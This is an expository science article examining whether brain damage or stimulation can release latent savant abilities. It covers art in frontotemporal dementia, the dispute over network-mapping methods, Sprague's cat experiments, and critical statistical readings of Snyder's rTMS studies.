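Five of the eight patients with Alzheimer's declined artistically, and none of the 19 with temporal FTD did. Part of this difference arose because the Alzheimer's patients were more likely to have technique to lose. Six of the eight were already artists, whereas only eight of the 19 patients with temporal FTD had any earlier interest in their field.

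The contrast remains when only people with earlier experience are compared. Four of those six Alzheimer's patients declined, but none of the eight temporal patients did. If the two diseases had the same effect, all four declines would fall in the Alzheimer's group only about 1.5% of the time. That figure depends on the cases being a fair sample, which they are not, because doctors write up surprising patients and 16 of the 19 temporal cases come from papers by Miller and his colleagues.

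The most likely reason for the difference is that Alzheimer's disease often damages visuospatial skills (the ability to judge shapes and positions), while temporal FTD tends to spare them. These skills were normal in nine of the ten temporal FTD patients with reported test results. Among the patients with Alzheimer's and other diseases outside the FTD group, six of the eight whose art declined had impaired visuospatial skills. Calderone, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease*, add that people with Alzheimer's come to prefer simple and familiar art. Intact visuospatial skills explain why a painter with FTD can keep painting, but not why someone who has never painted would start.

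### How atrophy network mapping works

To look for a cause in the brain, Friedberg and colleagues first compared where the two groups of patients had lost tissue and found no difference. Both groups had the usual pattern of shrinkage in the anterior temporal lobes, greater on the left.

They then tried atrophy network mapping, which asks what the damaged tissue would normally be connected to. The method has four steps:

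1. The researchers compare a patient's structural scan with scans from healthy people, 397 of them in this study, and mark the 1% of the brain with the greatest loss of tissue for someone of that age and sex.
2. They take functional MRI scans of healthy people at rest, here 175, and find the average signal in the places marked in the patient. They correlate this signal with the signal everywhere else in the brain. A negative correlation, or anticorrelation, means that activity in one place tends to fall when activity in the other rises.
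3. They keep only the connections that are very consistent across the healthy people. The threshold in this study was a *t* value of at least 7 in either direction, where *t* measures how far an average lies from zero relative to its uncertainty.
4. They lay the patients' maps on top of one another, count how many share each connection, and compare the artistic patients with the others.

None of these steps uses the patients' own brain activity. The finished map shows how the areas damaged by the disease are connected in healthy brains, so what happens in a patient after the damage must be inferred.

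The maps of all 17 artistic patients shared one region, in the upper inner part of the occipital lobes on both sides. This region is part of the visual cortex and helps to guide reaching and form mental images. In healthy people, its activity was anticorrelated with that of the areas where the patients had lost tissue. Friedberg and colleagues inferred that the damaged areas normally suppress this region, so losing them disinhibits it. Anticorrelation alone cannot establish this, because both areas may instead be responding to a third.

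The more serious difficulty is that the same region appeared in 45 of the 51 comparison patients who had not taken up art. Six patients lacked it, and all six were in the comparison group. Suppose that the region had nothing to do with art and that the six exceptions were scattered at random among the 68 patients. The chance that all six would land among the 51 non-artists is

(51/68) × (50/67) × (49/66) × (48/65) × (47/64) × (46/63) ≈ 0.16

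A 16% chance is far too high to count as evidence of a link. The cluster was somewhat larger in the artistic group, but a direct statistical comparison of the full maps showed no difference between the groups. A second comparison, limited to patients with the semantic variant, also showed no difference.

Even if the link were real, the region would hardly help predict who will paint. If the comparison patients are typical of the 672 people in the cohort who did not become artists, about 593 of those people would have the same connection, along with the 17 who did become artists. A patient with the connection would then have a 2.8% chance of being an artist, compared with 2.5% for patients in general.

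A region of visual cortex also cannot explain every kind of new work. De Souza and colleagues list three temporal patients who began to write or rhyme and two who took up music. Two of the three who began to write or rhyme had atrophy mainly on the left. Friedberg and colleagues looked only for visual art, so they would have missed such patients.

Friedberg and colleagues did find one difference between the groups. Among the artistic patients, but not the comparison patients, those with more tissue in the occipital region also tended to have more in the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand. They suggest that frequent drawing may have changed both areas, or that the pattern may be a lifelong trait that makes some people more likely to take up art. A lifelong trait would count against a skill common to everyone, because the future artists would have been different to begin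 with. With only 17 artistic patients, a few unusual brains could also have produced the pattern.

### The dispute over network mapping

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that lesion network mapping tends to produce much the same map whatever the disease. Their criticism includes atrophy network mapping, which is a form of the same approach.

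Their argument rests on a short piece of algebra. Let C be a table of the average connection between every pair of brain regions in healthy people, and let M record which regions are damaged in each patient. The group map is then essentially

map = sum of the rows of (M × C)

Multiplying M by C selects the rows of C for the damaged regions, and the last step adds them up. C is the same for every disease. If the damage is scattered across the brain, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which is unrelated to any particular symptom. If the damage is concentrated in one area, the total mostly reflects that area's network and its anticorrelations with opposing networks.

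Doctors diagnose FTD partly by the location of the damage, so the damage is concentrated in certain regions. The method may therefore show anticorrelation with a distant region of the visual cortex in almost anyone with FTD. The same region appeared in the 45 comparison patients, which fits this explanation well.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues also tested the method on real data. When they moved the lesions from one published study to random places 1,000 times, the new maps typically correlated at 0.75 or more with the original. They had lesion data for 78 published maps and could not distinguish 70 of them from maps of random lesions. They also criticised the threshold that Friedberg and colleagues used, because on average 64% of the brain passed it with invented lesions. That figure would probably be lower in the dementia study, which had a reference set of 175 people, whereas van den Heuvel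 and colleagues used about 1,000 healthy people. Because *t* grows with the square root of the sample size, a connection in the smaller set has to be about 2.4 times as strong, relative to its variation between people, to reach the same threshold.

Aaron Boes, one of the method's developers, said in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that researchers can deal with the problem by using well-matched comparison groups. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that his co-developer Michael Fox and the Harvard psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps were specific to particular conditions. Van den Heuvel answered that extra tests cannot fix a method that draws every map from a single table of connections. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who belongs to neither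 camp, thinks the truth lies between the two positions.

The dispute hardly affects the occipital finding, because both sides have reason to doubt it. Friedberg and colleagues compared their artists with well-matched patients, as the defenders recommend, and the region did not distinguish the two groups. The critics would not have trusted the map anyway.

In *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease Onto a Common Brain Circuit*, Kutsche, Taylor, Fox and colleagues (2025) built a rival map from 36 brain-imaging studies of 857 healthy people, using the locations that became active during creative tasks. The locations differed greatly between studies, but in 86% of the studies they belonged to a network whose activity was negatively correlated with that of the right frontal pole, the very front of the brain on the right. The result held up in comparisons with random locations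 and with 150 studies of working memory. Kutsche and colleagues suggest that the frontal pole may actively suppress creativity, but they call the idea speculative.

Kutsche and colleagues then returned to the dementia patients from UCSF. The tissue that the artistic patients had lost was, on average, anticorrelated with the regions active in creative tasks (P = 0.04), while the other patients showed no such relation (P = 0.86). Significance in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ, and a P value of 0.04 is weak evidence by itself. They also found that the occipital region was not specific to creativity.

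Studies of patients with frontal pole injuries are also inconclusive. Kutsche and colleagues cite a study in which such patients did better than healthy people on one creative task. But de Souza and colleagues describe an experiment by Simone Shamay-Tsoory's team in which people with frontal pole damage were less original than people with damage elsewhere. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the frontal pole held creativity back.

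### Measuring activity in the patients themselves

To observe neural disinhibition directly, researchers would have to measure a patient's brain before and after the new skill appears. Friedberg and colleagues studied one such patient, a woman with the semantic variant. She began to paint during the 14 months between two positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. She worked in coloured pencil and preferred bright colours and subjects other than people.

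By the second scan, glucose use had fallen in her frontal and anterior temporal lobes, as expected, but had risen in ten other regions, most of them in the occipital lobes. In the occipital region from the network maps, it rose from exactly average for a healthy person of her age to 0.83 standard deviations above average. This is the study's best evidence that part of the visual cortex became more active as art appeared.

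The rise is modest, since about one healthy person in five would score at least as high as she did on the second scan. It may also have resulted from her painting, because looking closely at colours and shapes all day makes heavy use of the visual cortex. Friedberg and colleagues had no repeat scans of similar patients who did not paint, so they could not tell whether the same rise occurs in the semantic variant without art. Repeat scans of a few such patients would be more informative than another network map.

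*Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, which measured connections in the patients' own brains. Their disease had begun in the right temporal lobe. Connections had weakened in a lower network on the right side of the brain and strengthened in an upper one that the disease had largely spared. The stronger connections were associated with an intense focus on fixed interests, whatever those interests were. For some patients the interest was art, but the study did not examine artistic skill.

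### Disinhibition, craving and encouragement

Friedberg and colleagues found behavioural disinhibition in nine of the 17 new artists (53%) and in 38 of the 51 comparison patients with the same disease (75%). The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.10), but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the artists had simply lost their inhibitions. These figures show only whether patients had the symptom at all, so a particular form of it, such as indifference to other people's opinion of one's pictures, could still matter.

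Didic and colleagues describe Patrick, a physiotherapist whose wife, Ana, first noticed changes in him when he was 53. He talked endlessly, made sexual jokes and neglected his appearance. At 55 he was diagnosed with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (FTD), and scans showed severe shrinkage of both anterior temporal lobes, slightly worse on the left. He collected shells, scraps of metal and other discarded objects and made art by sewing or gluing them to hats, shoes and clothes. Ana later thought he had quietly begun doing this before the diagnosis. He died at 67.

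Didic and colleagues propose that Patrick's art came from a shift in control between two brain systems. One fits behaviour to social rules and other outside signals, and the other starts actions based on inner wishes. Damage to the first would have disinhibited the second, producing a "craving" to make things. His constant activity and lack of apathy fit this proposal, but it remains a hypothesis because the team did not measure either system in him. It also explains his urge to make things better than it explains his skill.

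Neurologists disagree about whether such work is creative. In an earlier study, de Souza and colleagues gave a standard test of creative thinking to patients with behavioural variant FTD. The patients produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than healthy people and other patients did. The originality they showed came partly from repetition and unprompted sexual content. Some researchers therefore call such output "pseudo-creative". De Souza and colleagues know of no case in which the test was given to one of the rare patients who produce new art, so it does not settle whether those patients' work is creative. Most of the artists who rated the retired dental secretary's drawings found them beautiful and creative, but one found them similar to a six-year-old girl's. Didic and colleagues count Patrick's work as creative partly because it did him good. That is a reasonable way to value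 the work, but it does not show whether he had acquired an unusual skill.

Friedberg and colleagues believe the change is widespread in FTD, yet few patients make art. They suggest that other conditions must be met, "such as a latent visual artistic talent or a conducive environment". If latent talent separates the few who paint from the many who don't, then most people lack it, and the latent-capacity hypothesis is wrong about them. If the environment makes the difference, the hypothesis could still be true of everyone. Patrick's environment was favourable. Some neighbours thought it shameful that he rummaged around dustbins, but Ana let him carry on and filled their home with what he made, and her cousin made a documentary about him. In a less patient household, the shells and scraps he collected might have been thrown away, and his medical record would have described only hoarding.

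## How could damage improve an ability?

The best-established case of brain damage improving an ability comes from experiments on cats, which James Sprague described in 1966 in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*. He removed the visual cortex and the neighbouring temporal cortex from one side of a cat's brain, and the cat went blind in the opposite half of its visual field. Physiologists considered this kind of blindness, called hemianopia, permanent. The midbrain has a superior colliculus on each side, which helps an animal detect things and turn towards them. When Sprague removed the one opposite the cortical damage, sight returned to the blind half.

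The cat could see normally before the first operation, so it already had the ability before the second. When someone takes up painting after a stroke, it is disputed whether they already had the ability. The Sprague effect therefore supports one half of the latent-capacity hypothesis, that inhibition can hold back a working ability and damage can release it. It is not evidence either way about whether people have savant skills to release.

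### How brain regions compete

Sprague explained the effect by competition between the two sides of the brain. Suppose that the surgeon removes the visual cortex on the left:

1. In a healthy cat, the left colliculus deals with the right half of the visual field and the right colliculus with the left half. Each inhibits the other, and the two are in balance.
2. The loss of the left visual cortex upsets this balance. The left colliculus is physically intact, but it stops working properly. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* describes this as indirect damage to circuits that the surgeon never touched.
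3. Inhibition from the right side keeps the left colliculus depressed, so the cat ignores whatever appears on its right.
4. The surgeon removes the right colliculus, or cuts the bridge of fibres between the two. The inhibition stops, the left colliculus recovers, and the cat responds to things on its right again.

The same reasoning applies to hemispatial neglect, in which people with damage to one parietal lobe fail to notice things on the opposite side. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, the damaged hemisphere can no longer inhibit the healthy one, which then inhibits the damaged hemisphere more. The patient loses more function than the dead tissue alone explains, and some of that extra loss may be reversible.

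In rare cases, further brain damage has reversed a deficit. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) cites a patient whose right parietal damage caused neglect of the left side until a second lesion, near the left frontal eye field, reversed it. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour whose neglect of the left side disappeared after damage to a superior colliculus. Usually, though, a second injury makes a patient worse.

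Disrupting competition between brain regions can also improve performance in a healthy brain. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) reviews studies in which magnetic pulses suppressed one parietal cortex and spatial attention improved. Under the rivalry account, attention should improve because the opposite parietal cortex is no longer inhibited, but the suppressed side should perform its own function less well.

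Sprague correctly described the effect but apparently misidentified the pathway behind it. By the time he returned to the question 24 years later, experiments had shown that the important fibres in the bridge did not run from one colliculus to the other. *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior* (Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague, 1990) reported that killing cells in part of the substantia nigra, a nearby structure that sends inhibitory fibres to the colliculi, also restored the cats' ability to turn towards things they saw. *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* (Ciaramitaro, Todd and Rosenquist, 1997) confirmed that the colliculus has to be released from inhibition, whatever the source of that inhibition.

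Researchers needed decades of surgery on animals to trace the inhibition to its source in a small part of the midbrain. Nobody has identified the inhibiting fibres for savant skills. The idea of rivalry is much better supported in stroke medicine, but even there Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*, ask whether it leads to effective treatment.

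### Recovery is different from doing better than normal

Neurologists traditionally infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. In a 1996 review, the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur collected cases in which brain damage instead improved a function, which he called paradoxical functional facilitation. In *Paradoxical functional facilitation and recovery in neurological and psychiatric conditions* (2011), he distinguishes two main forms. In "double-hit recovery", a second lesion repairs a deficit, as in Sprague's cats. In "lesion facilitation", patients outperform healthy people.

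Acquired savants could not paint or play before their injuries, so they would have to be examples of lesion facilitation. This makes the Sprague effect a weaker precedent than it first appears, because it returns an animal towards normal, while a savant skill is supposed to go far beyond what the person could do when healthy.

Brain damage can sometimes improve performance, an effect called lesion facilitation. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues with a matchstick puzzle that requires an unusual move. Only 43% of healthy people solved it, compared with 82% of patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe. Presumably the patients were less fixed on the obvious moves. They still relied on arithmetic learned at school, and the puzzle required one good idea rather than a trained skill.

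Healthy people who study a list of related words often "remember" a word that fits the theme but was not on the list. Snyder notes that people with semantic dementia, which affects the brain region most important to his hypothesis, make fewer of these errors. They are worse at grasping the theme, so it misleads them less. A weaker grasp of concepts can therefore improve a test score without adding any new ability.

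Computer models offer two ways in which damage could help. Sajid and colleagues simulated a person who hears a word and repeats it. They ran each version of the model for 100 trials, 50 times over:

| Damage to the model | Correct after 100 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Weakened connections between regions | 62% |
| The same, plus mild damage within a region from trial 20 | 84.5% |
| The same, plus severe damage within a region from trial 20 | 34% |

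The mild second lesion helped by making the model's connections change more in response to each new trial. This made practice more effective, so the model relearned the task, but it still did not reach the undamaged score.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports a Sprague effect in a network of only 19 artificial neurons. The connections were fixed, so the network could not learn, and inhibition between competing units was enough to produce the effect. Damage can help by releasing an existing function or by making a system more ready to learn.

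### Three accounts of savant skills

In Snyder's account, concepts compete with details and normally suppress them. He suggests that this saves effort, because once the brain has identified an object, the label is usually more useful than the angles and shading used to identify it. Suppressing details also speeds up decisions when someone has only a partial view.

A picture of a face is easier to copy when it is upside down, because the face is harder to recognize and the lines are easier to see as lines. This supports the idea that meaning interferes with drawing. But turning the picture upside down gives only a modest benefit to people with healthy brains, so the interference may explain only a small part of the difference between most people and a good portraitist.

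Snyder writes that the precise mechanism is "not yet resolved" but may involve an unusual imbalance between the hemispheres, in which the left works less than normal and the right compensates. The inhibition could therefore come from the concept networks in particular or from the left hemisphere in general. A general left-hemisphere source would fit more of the patients, including Thomas-Anterion's painter with damage to the left insula, but it would be harder to refute.

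Miller and Seeley emphasise visual processing instead. In their account, the anterior temporal lobes and the orbital cortex, which lies above the eyes, normally restrain the visual areas at the back of the brain. When disease destroys these regions, the visual areas become more active and visual ability improves. Didic and colleagues note that Miller also thought his patients' loss of social inhibition may have helped their art.

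Snyder's account requires only better access to what the visual system already produces, whereas Miller and Seeley's requires the visual system to do more than it did before. The one patient whom Friedberg's team scanned before and after she began to paint is relevant mainly to Miller and Seeley's claim.

Treffert proposes a sequence he calls the three Rs. In his Scientific American account, it begins with "recruitment", a rise in electrical activity in undamaged cortex, often in the right hemisphere. "Rewiring" then connects previously unconnected regions. The last step is the "release" of a dormant capacity through the newly connected areas.

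The rewiring step fits a skill that develops over months better than one that appears within days. It also fits poorly with an experiment Treffert himself cites as evidence, in which a weak current through the scalp helped healthy people solve a puzzle during a single session. If the current worked, it must have changed activity in existing circuits, since a session is too short for the brain to build new pathways between regions.

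Treffert's view of what the brain releases is more controversial. He writes that savants "know things" that nobody taught them, and concludes that they must somehow inherit the knowledge. His example is Alonzo Clemons, who had no art training but knew how to build an armature, the internal frame that holds up a sculpture. But Clemons had been modelling animals since childhood, and anyone who models a clay horse without a frame soon learns that the legs need support.

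Inherited knowledge is even less plausible for other savant skills. The Gregorian calendar dates from 1582 and the piano from about 1700, so humans have not had time to evolve an innate knowledge of how to use either. Treffert also gives a milder version, in which people inherit "predispositions" for processing images or understanding the rules of music. This is much more credible, but such predispositions would only make people ready to learn these skills.

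### Do animals have the same access?

If concepts hide details, animals might notice more than people do, because they have no words for what they see. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, argued in *Animals in Translation* (2005) that animals resemble autistic savants in this way. Snyder and five researchers on animal behaviour disagreed. In *Are Animals Autistic Savants?* (Vallortigara et al., 2008), they argued that animals, like most people, process what they sense according to rules and categories.

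Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, can remember thousands of places where it has hidden food. But Vallortigara and colleagues point out that it does not seem worse than other birds at other tasks, whereas savants have impairments alongside their skills. They regard the bird's memory as an evolved specialisation, not a sign of privileged access. They admit that nobody had looked for a compensating reduction elsewhere in its brain.

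Researchers have also tested whether animals see the parts before the whole. Pigeons attended to details in some experiments and to the overall pattern in others, depending on the pictures and the procedure. Experiments with chicks showed a difference between the hemispheres. When researchers scattered grain among pebbles, chicks using the left hemisphere sorted the objects into food and non-food and avoided the pebbles. Chicks using the right hemisphere pecked at both, apparently treating each object as something new. This fits Snyder's view that the left hemisphere imposes categories, and it shows why categories are useful to an animal looking for food.

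In the same article, Grandin replied that animals have to store memories as pictures, sounds and other sensations because they have no verbal language, and argued that such memories are naturally more detailed. In her view, dementia had uncovered in Miller's patients a kind of thinking that people share with animals. She also proposed a test, predicting that birds with savant-like memories would need more trials than other birds to switch from responding to a light to responding to a sound. The nutcracker evidence does not test this prediction, because being good at several tasks is not the same as switching easily between them.

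In their critique, Vallortigara and colleagues write that the right hemisphere attends to "details", but they specify that they mean the parts of an object that remain after early vision has grouped edges into shapes, not raw sensory information. If releasing the right hemisphere gives access only to these parts, a person might notice the shape of a horse's ear more readily but would not see the unprocessed edges and shading that Snyder describes.

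### What release can and cannot add

A simple formula makes the limits of Snyder's account easier to see:

usable detail = D − w × C

D is the strength of the detail signal, C is the strength of the concept signal, and w is how strongly concepts suppress detail. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that D is 10, w is 0.75 and C is 8:

10 − 0.75 × 8 = 4

Now suppose that damage halves the concept signal:

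10 − 0.75 × 4 = 7

Usable detail has risen by 75%, although the detail signal, D, is still 10. Release lets a person use more of what the brain already holds, but usable detail could not exceed 10 even if the damage removed the concept signal entirely.

In the formula, D is zero for piano technique in someone who has never played, because the brain holds no finger movements for a concept to suppress. Halving or even removing C still leaves nothing to use. If the person has picked up a little from playing another instrument, D might be 2, and release could provide at most 2. The same limit applies to the definitions and methods that a mathematician needs.

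In Miller and Seeley's account, D itself would change. If the visual areas became more active and D rose from 10 to 12, usable detail would rise from 4 to 6 without any loss of concepts. This would strengthen the visual signal but would not supply knowledge of music or mathematics.

The formula leaves out how concepts help. To draw a horse from memory, a person has to recall which details belong to horses. Suppose the concept contributes 0.75 × C to the drawing while suppressing detail by the same amount. Detail and the concept's contribution then total 4 + 6 = 10 before the damage and 7 + 3 = 10 afterwards, so there is no gain. This may be why two of Friedberg's patients made animals that belonged to no particular species. Copying a horse in front of the artist depends much less on the concept.

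Savant skills can be sorted by how much of the necessary information an untrained adult already has:

| Skill | Already in the brain | Still to be learned | Fit with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from observation | Shapes and proportions of the thing in view | Control of the pencil | Good |
| Estimating how many dots are on a screen | A visual signal from every dot | Very little | Good |
| Drawing from memory | Stored details, partly organised by concepts | Control of the pencil | Moderate |
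| Naming a note by ear | The frequency of the sound | The names of the notes | Moderate |
| Calendar calculation | Some familiar dates, perhaps fast arithmetic | The structure of the calendar | Poor |
| Playing the piano | Tunes and a feeling for harmony | Finger technique and the keyboard | Poor |
| Composing | Tunes and a feeling for harmony | Musical form, and notation if the piece is written down | Poor |
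| Proving theorems | A sense of space and quantity | Definitions and methods of proof | Very poor |

Estimating number fits the latent-capacity hypothesis well because Snyder can say exactly how concepts would interfere. People unconsciously group dots into patterns, and their estimates change with the arrangement even when the number stays the same. Someone who grouped less should make fewer of these errors.

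Absolute pitch is harder for Snyder's theory to explain. He argues that everyone's ears and brain already analyse the frequency of a sound, which is true. But naming a note also requires a label, and in his theory savants gain access to detail because labels influence them less. Calendar calculation is harder still, because dates and weekdays are themselves labels, with no sensory detail underneath. Explaining it would require Snyder and Mitchell's older suggestion of hidden arithmetic machinery, which is a separate hypothesis.

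Snyder describes savant skills as "largely imitative". On that description, his theory was never meant to explain an original composition such as Cicoria's piano piece, and it does not cover the advanced mathematics that Padgett studied. Popular accounts still often cite both men as proof that everyone has an inner savant.

### Snyder's arguments from the cases

Snyder's main argument is that savant skills can appear suddenly in people with no previous interest or ability. He reasons that a skill that appears too quickly to have been learned must have been there already. The argument would be powerful if someone had tested the skill on the day it appeared. But Hoffmann and colleagues write that the onset of new abilities after head injury is highly variable and difficult to determine. In many of the better-described cases, people suddenly developed an urge rather than a skill.

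An ability can also appear suddenly when the underlying change is gradual. In the formula, suppose that a drawing looks impressive only when usable detail reaches 6. A slow disease could reduce the concept signal from 8 to 5.4 without anyone noticing a difference, and a slight further loss would then take the patient over the threshold. Steady practice could also take a person over it, and relatives would be surprised by the sudden improvement in either case.

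Snyder also cites experts on congenital savants who report that the core ability does not improve with practice. But the businessman improved, and ten of the eleven sudden savants said they did too. These cases lack one of the features that led Snyder to think of savant skills as just "reading off" information.

His argument from narrow range starts from the observation that savants in every culture have the same few skills, and that many have several at once. He thinks this would be "highly coincidental" if the skills were not latent. The pattern does need an explanation, but a latent skill in everyone is only one possibility. Strong attention to detail could lead many autistic people to art, music and numbers even if other people have no latent skill in them. These are also activities that someone can practise alone for hours.

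The range of skills is wider in acquired cases, where Hoffmann and colleagues list languages, architecture and comedy alongside art and music. Defending Snyder's argument by saying that a new talent for comedy is not a true savant skill would make it circular, since the range would then be narrow only because researchers had excluded everything outside it.

Snyder's remaining argument is that acquired skills sometimes fade when the patient recovers. This is his best prediction, since a healed brain should resume the inhibition and hide the skill again. If the skill came from practice alone, we would not expect it to fade, because people do not normally forget how to draw when their health improves. But they may lose the desire to draw, as the accountant did while he recovered from his stroke.

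Serrell appears to be a counterexample. At 50, four decades after the baseball hit him, he could still name the day of the week for a given date, and Treffert reports that his memory for daily events had become even more detailed. However, Serrell never saw a doctor after the injury, so nobody knows whether his brain recovered. If the damage is permanent, the skill could also be permanent under Snyder's theory.

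Researchers could use fading to tell whether a skill was released or learned if they measured the skill itself while the inhibition weakened and returned. They would need to have the same person draw or estimate before, during and after the change, whether or not the person felt like it. They can't plan these tests around an injury, because nobody knows in advance who will have one, but they can plan them around magnetic stimulation, whose effects on the cortex usually wear off within about an hour.

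## Can brain stimulation produce savant-like skills in healthy people?

Between 2003 and 2012, Snyder's group at the University of Sydney reported that stimulating the temporal lobes changed how some healthy people drew. It also seemed to help people spot misprints, estimate large numbers, avoid false memories and solve puzzles. The studies were small, with 11 to 60 participants each. Other researchers have tried to replicate only some of them, and most of these attempts failed. Snyder wrote in his 2009 review that the evidence was preliminary and needed independent replication.

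Unlike most reports on injured patients, these experiments do not depend on anyone's memory of what a person could do beforehand.

### How the two methods work, and what a sham session is for

In repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), a researcher holds a coil of wire against the head and sends short bursts of current through it. Each burst creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and produces an electric current in the cortex underneath, strong enough to make nerve cells fire. Several minutes of slow pulses, at around one per second, usually make that patch of cortex less active for a while. Researchers call this a "virtual lesion" because it is meant to mimic damage but wears off.

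In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a researcher straps two wet sponge electrodes to the head and runs a current of one or two milliamps between them. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire by itself, but it can change how readily they fire. In the standard account, the cortex becomes more excitable under the positive electrode (the anode) and less excitable under the negative one (the cathode). The sponges often measure about 5 by 7 centimetres and the current spreads well beyond them, so aiming at the left anterior temporal lobe also stimulates a good deal of the surrounding brain.

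People who know their brain is being stimulated may try harder or expect to see things differently. They also get better at a test by taking it again. A sham session is supposed to reproduce these influences without the stimulation. This is fairly easy for tDCS. The current makes the skin itch or tingle at first, so the researcher turns it on and then switches it off after about 30 seconds without telling the person.

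A convincing sham is harder to arrange for rTMS. Each real pulse clicks loudly and taps the scalp, and near the temple it can make the facial muscles twitch. A sham coil that only clicks feels different, and a participant who has both sessions can compare them. Even a perfect sham cannot show that the location matters, so researchers have to test that by applying real pulses to another part of the brain.

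### Drawing and proofreading

Snyder's group published its first experiment in *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003). Eleven right-handed male students received low-frequency pulses for 15 minutes. They drew a dog, a horse or a face from memory before the pulses, during them, immediately afterwards and 45 minutes later, with one minute for each drawing.

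Four of the 11 participants changed their drawing style markedly. In some cases the drawings went back to normal within 45 minutes. One participant later wrote in a published account that he could hardly recognise the drawings as his own, although he had watched himself make them.

Eight of the students also had a sham session, including only two of the four whose drawings changed. Those two changed their style with the real pulses, and none of the eight did with the sham. If the pulses did nothing and each change was equally likely to happen in either session, both would happen in the real session one time in four.

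The same students read familiar proverbs in which a word such as "the" appeared twice in a row. Nearly everyone missed the extra word, even after seeing the proverb several times. Two students noticed it more often during or just after the pulses than before them or 45 minutes later. From Snyder's description, these must be the same two students who changed their drawing style and also had the sham session, so all the controlled evidence of improvement or change comes from two people.

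The overlap slightly supports Snyder's hypothesis. If the two students whose proofreading improved had been a random pair from the 11, the chance that both were among the four with altered drawings would have been about 11% (4/11 × 3/10). A shared cause would make such an overlap more likely, but that cause could be as simple as alertness, since a person who is more awake may both draw differently and read more carefully.

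A change of style also isn't an improvement in skill. Someone who has drawn a horse twice may draw it differently the third time out of boredom, or because a coil is tapping the side of his head. The drawings that returned to normal are some evidence against boredom, but they are not evidence against an effect of the tapping.

The closest thing to an independent replication came a year later. In *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain*, Young, Ridding and Morrell (2004) applied rTMS to the frontotemporal region of 17 people and tested a wider range of skills, including drawing, mathematics, calendar calculation and memory for facts. Five of the 17 (29%) improved during the stimulation, close to the 36% whose drawings changed in Sydney. In his review, Snyder counts the result in favour of his hypothesis.

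Testing many skills gives each participant more chances to improve by luck. If the pulses did nothing and each participant had a one in 20 chance of appearing to improve on any one skill, about three of the 17 would appear to improve on at least one of just the four skills listed above. Young later said that most of the improvements were not statistically significant, and that a follow-up study found no effect. She thought the general idea plausible but gave up the work because too much was uncertain, including where to aim the coil and how long the effects last.

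The target is uncertain in Snyder's work too. The title of the 2003 paper refers to the left fronto-temporal lobe, while his review describes the same experiment as inhibition of the left anterior temporal lobe. It matters for his theory whether the pulses reached the concept area or mainly disturbed the frontal lobe beside it.

### Estimating how many dots are on a screen

Snyder's 2006 experiment is the most impressive of the series because it tested a skill that needs almost no training, with answers that were plainly right or wrong. Twelve right-handed people saw between 50 and 150 dots on a screen for a second and a half, too briefly to count them. Each person had one session with real rTMS and another with sham. In each session, they made 20 estimates before the stimulation, 20 just after it and 20 an hour later.

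Ten of the 12 estimated more accurately just after the real pulses than before them. Eight of those ten were worse again an hour later, and none of the eight showed the same rise and fall in the sham session. Snyder gives the probability of such a result by chance as less than one in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001). His figure can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Each person took three tests in the real session. If the pulses did nothing and each test was equally likely to be the best, the middle one would be best with a probability of 1/3.
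2. In the sham session, the middle test would *not* be best with a probability of 2/3.
3. The chance that one person shows both results is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so two or three people out of 12 should do so by luck.
4. The chance that eight or more do so is the sum of the chances for 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 people:

P(8 or more) = Σ C(12, *k*) × (2/9)^*k* × (7/9)^(12−*k*) ≈ 0.0012

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 12. The answer is about one in 815, which rounds to the published 0.001.

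A probability like this has its usual meaning only if the researchers chose the pattern before they looked at the scores. They could have chosen a simpler one, such as whether each person did better just after the pulses than just before. Ten of the 12 did. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of ten or more improving would be about 0.019, which is 16 times the figure for the more elaborate pattern. Still, selection alone could explain the result only if the researchers had many patterns to choose from. Even with 40 unrelated patterns, the chance of finding one as unlikely as this would be only about 5%.

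The calculation also leaves out people who did the reverse, peaking just after the sham but not after the real pulses. None of the eight did, so only the other four participants could have. If none of them did, the split is eight to none, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance with a probability of 0.008. If two of them did, the split is eight to two and the probability rises to 0.11. Jarrett (2006), in *Rare counting ability induced by temporarily switching off brain region*, reports that scores fell slightly in the sham condition, so probably few of the four peaked just after the sham.

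The greater worry is blinding, because participants could easily have felt the difference between the real treatment and the sham. According to Jarrett, the sham made the same noises, but the researchers applied it weakly and over a different part of the brain. Someone who has just had 15 minutes of obvious tapping at the temple may concentrate unusually hard on the next 20 estimates and then lose interest over the following hour. That would produce the same rise and fall without any release of hidden information. A strong, real pulse over another region would have been a better comparison.

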